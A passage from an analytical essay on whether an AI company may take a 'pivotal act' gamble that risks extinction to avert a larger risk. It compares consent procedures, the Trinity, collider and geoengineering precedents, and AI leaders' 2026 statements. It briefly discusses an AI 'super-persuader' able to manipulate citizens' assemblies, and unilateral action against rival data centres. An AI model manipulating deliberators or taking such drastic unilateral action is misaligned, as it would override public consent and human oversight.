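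The institute's leaders claimed more than the poll shows. Hardin quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the present unregulated development, but 16% were willing to see superhuman AI developed through normal business or as fast as possible. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, complained that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and said that the institute had done so, but its poll covered only 2,000 people in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

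Fewer Americans wanted a pause in the September 2026 poll than in this one, but the wording differed, so the drop may not reflect a change of opinion. Neither survey asked about the company's choice. A question about it would have to include both risks, identify who estimated them and offer alternatives, for instance: "If nobody acts, experts at one company think there is a 90% chance that AI kills everyone. They have a plan that they think has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Should they go ahead, should governments try to stop all such projects first, or should nobody do either?" Even then, the answers would be opinions formed in a few minutes and would not authorise anyone to act.

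### How long would it take to ask?

The obvious objection to any procedure is that everybody may be dead before it finishes. How likely that is depends on when the danger arrives, and the company's 90% estimate does not include a timeframe. The table shows the chance that disaster strikes while people are still deciding, if the 90% builds up at a steady rate over either five or twenty years.

| Procedure | Disaster comes first, if the 90% is spread over 5 years | The same, if it is spread over 20 years |
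|---|---|---|
| Outsiders check the estimate for one month | 4% | 1% |
| A citizens' assembly meets for three months | 11% | 3% |
| Two governments negotiate for six months | 21% | 6% |
| States negotiate a treaty for four years | 84% | 37% |

If a three-month assembly could find a way to lower the risk of the gamble from 50% to below 44%, waiting for it would be safer than acting today, even on the five-year schedule. If rivals would need two years to build anything dangerous, waiting would add no risk. A company that says there is no time is therefore also relying on a private estimate of when the disaster would happen. That estimate may also be right, but people who want to check the 90% will have the same reasons to check the date.

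Bostrom and colleagues think that governments may need to decide much faster than they do when they negotiate treaties, but they also name the alternative of slowing AI development enough for slower procedures to keep up. The company can start by slowing its own development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Six months is enough time for an outside check and an assembly, but not for negotiating a treaty from scratch.

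### Checking the estimate and consulting the public

An outside check is the quickest procedure and the hardest for the company to refuse. Specialists with no stake in the result could test the company's system in secure conditions, bound by the same secrecy as weapons inspectors. They could learn a lot about the gamble risk but less about the default risk, which depends on what rivals and governments will do. An outside check would also help with Viehoff's problem of telling who the expert is.

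One panel might be wrong, so approval could require several panels to agree. Suppose each panel would approve 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and that panels make their mistakes independently. Requiring all three of three panels to agree would cut the approval of bad plans to 0.8%, but would also reject about half of the good ones. Requiring only two of the three would approve about 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. If all the panels rely on data from the company, their mistakes will not be independent, and these figures will not hold. Which rule to use depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad plan than to reject a good one. That is a moral choice, and somebody has to be entitled to make it.

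A citizens' assembly could decide whether to take this risk better than a group of engineers could. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand citizens, chosen by lottery, who would spend perhaps a year on one issue with help from experts. In 2021 the Global Assembly tried a worldwide version, in which 100 people deliberated on climate change for 68 hours over about eleven weeks. A lottery to choose 1,000 people from all of humanity would select around 175 Indians, 170 Chinese, 40 Americans and two or three Malawians.

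Members of a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery could hear secret evidence, as juries do, which partly answers the worry that publicity would ruin a plan. They could also ask for options that the AI company had not offered. But they would have no authority over people who were not selected unless someone gave it to them. Ireland addressed this problem when it reconsidered its abortion law. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended a change, and then all voters decided in a referendum. The process took about eighteen months from the assembly's first meeting, and a referendum could not be kept secret.

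AI could also be used to manipulate the people asked to decide. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anybody into almost anything, and suggest that consent might then count only if people had their own AI adviser. A company with a system able to disable every rival project might also have one able to persuade a thousand citizens in an assembly. The company should therefore present its evidence and let others run the assembly.

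Steingrüber and Baum favour hybrids of expert judgement and public participation, though they are writing about which values to build into AI. For the gamble, a sensible hybrid would let outside specialists estimate the risks, let an assembly judge which risks are worth taking and for what purpose, and leave the final decision to governments that their citizens can punish. The company could then no longer claim that it had nobody to ask, although dissenters would still have no veto.

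### Treaties and steps that people can take back

Treaties are the slowest of these procedures, and delay makes this one harder. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². They cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years of negotiation a developer could do what takes 10²⁴ operations today with about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which approval is required.

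They suggest more specific conditions for ending the halt than the Superintelligence Statement does: an alignment field with years of successful results, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a single AI project that the world can monitor. They do not require a popular vote. Their plan would give the decision to a council that the farmer in Malawi did not choose, though he could find out who was on it.

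States do not have to wait for a complete treaty. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version that starts with measures to build confidence and make AI work more transparent. This is more gradual than what Yudkowsky and Soares advise. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how little time is left, small steps alone will not be enough, but governments that publish evidence, register chips and pause the largest training runs could still do more the following month.

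Unlike the gamble, most of these measures can be reversed. Governments can lift a pause that turns out to have been unnecessary and return chips they have locked away. Some losses will be permanent, since people will die of diseases that a safe AI might have cured, and a company that gives up its lead may not get it back. Even so, if a pause proves to be a mistake, people will still be alive to recognize it.

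The hardest case is a company that learns on a Monday that a rival will switch on a lethal system on Friday. No assembly could meet in time, and the company might have no better plan than the gamble. Even then it could call its government within the hour, and several governments could act against one data centre by Wednesday. This would be much easier if they had agreed beforehand on who gives the order, what evidence they need and which actions are allowed. Critch's idea of sharing such measures among many countries would fit here. People drawing up those rules in advance could also ban any gamble above a certain risk, or allow one in some narrow case, without knowing whose company would want to take it.

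## How earlier decisions under fear of global catastrophe were made

If a company gambled with everyone's life, its defenders could argue that scientists have done so before and humanity survived. AI researchers often cite the first atomic test, when physicists supposedly accepted a small chance of igniting the atmosphere. People later feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Advocates of cooling the planet by spreading particles in the stratosphere argue, much as the company does, that doing nothing would be worse.

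### The Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the heat of the explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and if that energy made the nitrogen around them fuse as well, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan, where his superior Arthur Compton was on holiday. (Philip Ball, in Nautilus, dates the visit to July 1943, but participants' accounts and most others put it in 1942.)

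In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer agreed nobody should build an atomic bomb unless calculations showed firmly that it could not explode the air or the sea. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, made the first calculation. He described it in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller then had the physicist Emil Konopinski work through the problem in more detail.

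Burning spreads through air only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. Where the physicists were unsure, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, supposing that nitrogen nuclei fuse as easily as their size allows and that each fusion releases the largest possible amount of energy. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The losses were thousands of times greater than the gains at lower temperatures, and the ratio fell to about 1.6 only at more than 100 billion degrees. That is roughly a hundred thousand times hotter than the air around a real bomb, and a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature.

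Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere in a classified report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. It ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, although Häggström quotes its ending as a warning the project ignored when it went ahead with that test. It also considers much larger bombs than the one tested. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which historians know only from references to it.

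The later date does not make the physicists' evidence at the time any better. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that before Trinity nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly rule out ignition. Teller himself told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the first test relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. (He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to say so.)

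### Three in a million

The probability of catastrophe usually cited for the Trinity test comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit would have allowed almost 7,000 expected deaths.

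There are good reasons to doubt the story. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes repeat his memoir almost word for word. The number has also changed in retelling. The addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

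In 1976 Bethe objected to assigning any probability to atmospheric ignition, writing that it "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but a probability can also describe how much somebody knows. Compton, who was responsible for the work and had not seen the calculations, had reason to be less certain than Bethe.

Later evidence supports Bethe. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Alexander Zucker, one of its scientists, recalled that nobody told the experimenters directly what the data were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no explosion could start a spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. Igniting the oceans would take about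 twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of some 20 million megatons.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project decided among themselves whether to accept the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), found no sign that they had raised it with the country's political leaders. Hitler did hear about the risk, and his armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that he was not delighted by the thought of ruling over a glowing star. The scientists' reasoning became public only afterwards. In March 1946, before the first underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Hans Bethe that an outsider would find any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe exceedingly weak. That month Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the air around a bomb reaches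 about a million degrees, while the centres of stars reach 20 million and still take millions of years to burn the same elements. He considered existing bombs safe by enormous margins but wanted a fresh check before anybody tested an improved design.

His caution about new designs was sensible. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected it to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in its fuel would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The atmosphere was never in danger, but excellent physicists had made a large mistake about which nuclei would react.

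### The colliders

The fear about colliders began outside the laboratories. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but raised the possibility that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new form of matter. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, calls it ironic that an attempt to calm one fear started another.

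A strangelet, a small piece of strange matter, would be dangerous only if several unlikely conditions all held. Strange matter would have to be stable, and small pieces of it would have to be negatively charged, which theory strongly disfavours. The collider would have to make such a piece, which would then have to survive being slowed by ordinary matter, absorb nuclei, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

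Brookhaven asked four physicists to investigate whether its collider, RHIC, could cause a catastrophe. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza et al., 1999) concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" every scenario and saw no reason to delay. It also cited the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck with comparable energies for billions of years. None of the four was a real outsider. Wilczek was one of them, and Wit Busza led one of the collider's experiments.

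The Moon's survival is weaker evidence of a collider's safety than it seems. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the lunar surface at great speed and might break up, whereas a collider could make one that moved slowly. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz addressed this problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They argued that slow strangelets made in space would have collected in stars and blown them up, so the number of exploding stars limits how large the risk can be. They judged the collider safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but admitted that somebody could always invent a hypothesis that the evidence didn't rule out.

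The physicist Adrian Kent took up the philosophers' question of how much risk is acceptable in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). He found the theoretical arguments generally convincing, but objected that physicists had presented the evidence from nature as if it were reassuring enough without them. Dar and his colleagues had shown only that the chance of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million. With six billion people alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent calculated that, to match existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk should be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

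Kent also found a mistake in the first version of the review, which described the limit set by Dar and his colleagues as a hundred million times lower than safety required. He pointed out that a limit that much weaker, which the review implied would be safe enough, would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* notes that the revised review explicitly declined to decide what level of risk was acceptable. This was fair, since physics does not answer that question. But nobody else addressed it, and RHIC had begun colliding gold nuclei in June 2000, about three months before Kent's papers appeared.

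RHIC went on colliding nuclei for a quarter of a century without harming anyone outside the laboratory.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), later advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's early assurance that colliders of that era could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at short distances, and some theorists came to hope that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN near Geneva, would produce tiny black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporating.

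In a 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered what would happen if black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) did not evaporate. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside it. White dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, could stop even the fast ones. Giddings and Mangano found that if a trapped black hole could destroy the Earth before the Sun dies, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be very old. In versions of the theory where those white dwarfs survive, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would burn out first.

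*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) used this result and found no basis for concern. CERN's safety panel wrote the review, and most of the panel's five members worked at CERN. A committee of outside scientists who advise CERN's governing council endorsed the finding. The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009, and physicists have found no black holes in its collisions.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this kind of reassurance in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety argument gives the risk only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *A* is the claim that it is sound and *X* is the catastrophe, then

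P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total risk is about one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the report's own figure would barely reduce the total. The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. White dwarfs were so useful to CERN because they provided such an argument.

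In 2005, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had also pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, since nobody would be left to notice one. They avoided this problem by reasoning that if natural disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they estimated that nature destroys a planet like ours less than once in a billion years.

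Doubt about its own reasoning affects the company with the pivotal act differently than it affected the collider physicists. Not running a collider would kill nobody, so allowing for mistakes could only make the physicists' experiment look more dangerous. The company is comparing two large risks and could be wrong about either. If it allows a 30% chance that the default risk is only 10%, as the diplomat thinks, the benefit of gambling shrinks from 40 percentage points to 16, even before it allows for mistakes about its own system.

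### Going to court

Wagner sued to stop RHIC and later, with Luis Sancho, the LHC. In the LHC case, they argued that US law required the government to prepare an environmental study because it had helped pay for the collider. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the case in September 2008 because the American contribution was too small for the law to apply, though she remarked that the debate concerned more people than just physicists. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give the plaintiffs standing, and that an environmental study would not have stopped a machine the United States did not control.

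European courts also turned down opponents of the Large Hadron Collider. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to halt its start-up. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010, holding that a general distrust of physical laws is not evidence of danger. It added that complainants must show at least a conceivable way the feared disaster could happen, however large that disaster would be.

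That seems right for the LHC, whose critics could not supply such a mechanism. But no court compared the risk with a standard of acceptable risk, so the lawsuits did not provide the outside judgement that Kent had found missing. A plaintiff suing the AI company would have an easier start, because the company itself believes in the mechanism.

### Cooling the planet without asking

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed particles that cooled the world by around half a degree. Solar geoengineering would imitate this by spreading reflective particles from aircraft or balloons. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen made the idea respectable in 2006, when he argued that scientists should study it because governments had failed so badly to cut emissions.

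The case for cooling the planet with reflective particles, like the case for the AI gamble, depends on the harm of doing nothing. Heatwaves, floods and failed harvests will kill people if the world keeps warming, and the particles might prevent many of those deaths. But they could also shift rainfall. Jim Haywood and colleagues found in 2013 that large eruptions in the northern hemisphere had preceded three of the four driest summers in the Sahel between 1900 and 2010. A programme that cooled Europe could bring drought to Niger. And if someone stopped a large programme suddenly, decades of masked warming would arrive within a few years.

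The philosopher Stephen Gardiner objected in 2010 to calling geoengineering the lesser evil. The countries that might use it have created much of the emergency and could still reduce it by cutting emissions, so he thinks presenting only two bad options hides their responsibility. An AI company that had helped start a race would face the same objection.

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examined consent in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016). Researchers often demand consent, and reject some methods for lack of it, but rarely explain what would count as consent. Under the Oxford Principles, which British academics drew up in 2009, researchers should consult the people they affect and ideally obtain their prior informed consent. The principles call for global agreement before anyone puts sulphate particles in the stratosphere, but do not specify whether that means agreement by governments, majorities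 or everybody.

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two weather balloons from Baja California, Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He then co-founded Make Sunsets, a company that sells "cooling credits". He told *MIT Technology Review* that it would be "morally wrong" not to do this. He had brought no instruments to show whether the balloons reached the stratosphere, and he had not asked the Mexican government or people living nearby.

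In January 2023, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit experiments like Iseman's in the country, citing the lack of notice and consent. His balloons carried a few grams of sulphur, too little to change the weather anywhere, so the ministry's complaint was about legitimacy. Mexicans did not have to show that the balloons had hurt anyone to object that the decision was not his to make.

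In 2021 Harvard researchers met a similar objection to a more careful project, a test flight from northern Sweden that would have released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, protested that nobody had consulted them. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them in April 2025. In 2024 Tennessee had banned releasing substances to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida made it a crime in the summer of 2025. Some supporters of these laws believe that aircraft trails are a secret spraying programme, but the legislatures had the authority to pass the bans. In May 2025 Britain's research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for climate-cooling research, including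 small outdoor experiments.

Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particle to cool the planet, raised $60 million in October 2025 and planned outdoor tests for 2026. Its chief executive says that it would deploy the particles only if governments asked. That leaves the final decision to governments, which have a better claim to make it, but Stardust's investors still gain if governments choose deployment. No treaty specifically governs deployment. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on a non-binding moratorium with exceptions for small studies, but the United States is not a party. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a United Nations expert panel on the subject, then withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree on it.

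### A negligible risk and a large one

| Case | Who decided | Risk of catastrophe they estimated | Who checked it | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | Leaders of the Manhattan Project | None, though Buck reported almost three in a million | Physicists inside the project | Nobody outside |
| RHIC, 2000 | Brookhaven and the US Department of Energy | None | Four physicists the laboratory chose, and later outside critics | Nobody outside |
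| LHC, 2008 | CERN and its member governments | None | A CERN panel and an outside committee | Member governments, but no public vote |
| Make Sunsets, 2022 | Its founders | No published estimate | Nobody | Its customers |
| The AI gamble | The company | 50%, against a default risk of 90% | Nobody | Nobody |

The physicists did not ask for the public's consent because they thought there was no danger, and imposing zero risk requires no permission. They were not asking anyone to accept a bad bet, though people could fairly complain that they judged their own work and explained themselves late or only under pressure.

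The company cannot use this defence. A 45% chance that its system kills everyone is 150,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. It could not appeal to Compton's memoir either, because he wrote there that he would have given up the bomb and accepted defeat unless he was sure that it would not end the world. The company would reply that Compton was comparing extinction with tyranny, while it is comparing one risk of extinction with another. That difference is real, so the earlier cases do not settle whether the company's gamble is justified. In none of them did people knowingly accept a large chance of extinction to avoid a larger one.

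The physicists could also learn from nature, because stars had burned the same elements and cosmic rays had struck the same kinds of matter for billions of years. Geoengineers can study volcanoes, but no comparable natural evidence exists for superintelligence, so an outside check of the company's figures would have to rely much more on judgement.

Geoengineering is closer in its reasoning, but it leaves much more room to change course than the company's deployment, which cannot be started on a small scale. A country could release a small amount of particles into the stratosphere, watch the effects and stop, and the particles would fall out within a year or two. Other governments would see it happening and could object.

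Trinity resembles the company's case most closely in the fear of a rival. The Americans hurried because they thought Germany might build the bomb first, but Germany had mostly given up by 1942. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) warns against expecting new technologies to follow the same path as the bomb, partly because the world was then at war.

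## AI companies that build what they say could kill everyone

The physicists at Los Alamos went ahead with the first atomic bomb test because they had calculated that it could not ignite the atmosphere. The heads of the leading AI companies have no such calculation for AI, yet they keep building it after saying publicly for years that it could kill everyone.

### What the leaders have said since 2023

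In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the worst case that year as "lights out for all of us". In May 2023 both men and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter about the risk of extinction. Häggström lists these statements to show that the companies' leaders cannot claim they were unaware of the danger.

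They have since become less willing to give numbers. In January, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) described the dangers but warned against "doomerism", by which he means treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. In July, Altman said AI probably wouldn't kill everyone but did not rule it out, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

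Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic in September drew more than 150 million views. In it, he wrote that executives who choose sensible words for the press express fear in private. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that Amodei told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Amodei put the chance of things going wrong at "not all that high", but no longer wanted to give a single number, because he thought "a 10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice. He would rather say that the risk is very low if the industry takes the right path and higher than 10% if it takes the wrong one. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

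Amodei's new way of speaking does not commit him to a lower estimate. Suppose the risk is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. If the two paths are equally likely, the overall risk is 21%, well inside his old range. Even with an 80% chance of the right path, it is almost 10%. He is right that thinking about paths is more useful to people who can choose one. A farmer in Malawi cannot choose, so for him the outcome of decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Washington is much like chance.

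Altman said in September that a 10% chance of killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable. He did not know how anybody could make such an estimate, but he thought companies should not take the risk "whether it's 10 or eight or six" (Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had never taken a 10% risk and never would (Mint, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*). These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, Altman does not know that OpenAI has kept it below 10%.

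Some of their staff are blunter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, as noted earlier. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he called this a personal view and thought the risk from present models low, but said researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one.

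### Someone else will build it

The companies' defence begins with their competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, gives an unusually full version of it:

1. Many actors can build powerful AI, and how dangerous it is depends on how carefully they build it.
2. A careful company that succeeds commercially shows that caution is affordable, and its rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei calls this the "race to the top".
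3. The total risk is therefore lower than it would be if the company did not exist.
4. Pausing AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first and because the benefits are so large.
5. Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely, and would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

As evidence, Amodei says he asks recruits who admired one of Anthropic's safety practices to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In a recent public example, Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI promised the same almost at once.

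The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its caution. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a company has more influence on others when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the whole field. A company therefore adds risk through its own systems and by making rivals hurry, and removes risk by setting an example. If its systems add 5 percentage points, hurrying rivals adds 4, and its example removes 10, the company lowers the total risk by one point. If its example removes only 8, the company raises the risk by one point, and stories about recruits can't show which case is true.

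Much of this defence applies the desperate gambler's reasoning over many years. The company with the pivotal act compares a high default risk, which it blames on others, with the smaller risk of acting itself. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic's side goes too slowly, the wrong people will control the technology and disaster will become very likely. He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he hopes to change what rivals do, which is much better than attacking their data centres. But he too asks people to accept a danger from his company because of his own estimate of the danger from everyone else.

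Amodei's promise to stop also depends on a private estimate, because Anthropic would have to decide for itself that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice this in time and act on it.

### Four firms and a 40% risk

Suppose four firms are building advanced AI, together they create a 40% risk of extinction, and the risk would be zero if none of them built it. If any one firm left, its staff and customers would move to the other three, and the risk would fall only to 39%. The table shows one way the risk might fall if the firms left one after another, and the figures below the second row are illustrative.

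| Firms still building | Risk of extinction | Points removed by the latest departure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | |
| 3 | 39% | 1 |
| 2 | 35% | 4 |
| 1 | 22% | 13 |
| 0 | 0% | 22 |

Each of the four firms assumes the other three will build AI anyway, so it counts only the one percentage point of extinction risk it adds. Together they take responsibility for four points of a 40% risk, leaving 36 points for which nobody takes responsibility. With eight billion people alive, the firms cause 3.2 billion expected deaths but acknowledge only 320 million.

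One percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, so a firm that could remove it by closing would need an extraordinary reason to stay open. Even a firm that raises the risk only slightly does terrible harm, so the defence depends heavily on the "race to the top", the claim that the firm makes things better.

Suppose four AI firms together create a 40% risk of human extinction, and each says the risk would rise to 41% without its good example. All four could be right, because each might restrain the other three a little. Showing that the world would be worse off if one firm quit therefore does not show that the four may carry on as a group.

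The firms might answer that a fifth developer, perhaps in China, would take over if they all stopped. But if that developer created only a 15% risk, because it started further behind and had more time for safety research, stopping together would still lower the risk by 25 percentage points. The leading companies are also mostly competing with each other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic are each a large part of the other's excuse for continuing.

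The example also shows why the firms need an agreement. Suppose each would accept 5 points of extra risk to stay in business. If one firm left alone, the risk would fall by only one point, so each stays. If all four left together, the risk would fall by 40 points, which each firm should prefer by its own standard. A firm that really regrets the race can therefore be expected to make a public, verifiable promise to stop if the others do.

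### Complicity and the chemist who could be replaced

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. The four firms' acts belong to such a set, but unlike the shooters, each firm does make a difference.

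Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds people accountable for a harm when they knowingly take part in the joint project that causes it, however much or little they contribute. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden, where a single bomber crew hardly affected the outcome. His principle fits the engineers within one company better than it fits rival companies, which share no plan. Parfit's principle applies even without a shared plan, as long as each firm can see what the group is doing.

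The best philosophical case for the careful developer is probably one that Bernard Williams described in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic man will take the job. Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences for wellbeing, would have to tell George to accept, and he doubted that they were right. In his view, a person's own projects and convictions matter, and we cannot treat George merely as a means of producing results.

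Many people will disagree with Williams and think that George should take the job and work slowly. But an AI company cannot easily justify its work the same way. George would help by working slowly, whereas Anthropic says it has the most influence when it leads. If George is wrong about the other chemist, he loses his self-respect and slightly changes when some weapons arrive, but an AI company that is wrong about its rivals may be the one that kills everybody.

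### Why the companies continue

Häggström suggests four explanations for why companies carry on despite knowing the risk, and thinks that all of them play a part:

- They think that if they do not build it, somebody else will. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible".
- Each company thinks it important for humanity that it gets there before the others.
- They have a macho confidence that they will solve alignment in time.
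- Markets and investors reward them for going on.

He adds that explaining behaviour does not excuse it. He compares a company that follows the market because somebody else would build the technology anyway to a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone does worse because each player does what is best for himself.

The first two explanations are also in tension. If somebody else will build the same thing anyway, it makes little difference who does, and a company has no public-spirited reason to take part. But if it matters enormously who builds it, the company's work matters enormously too, including any harm it does. A company cannot honestly use the first explanation to play down its blame and still claim extra credit under the second.

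The industry's history illustrates the second explanation. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit everyone. Others started OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led people to start Anthropic and xAI. Each company's founders hoped to make the outcome safer, but they added another competitor to the race.

Investors now have a larger part in AI development. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock market debut in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety. Häggström suspects that ambition and glory move Amodei more than money does, though he admits that guessing at other people's psychology may be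 unfair to them.

### The charge against utilitarians

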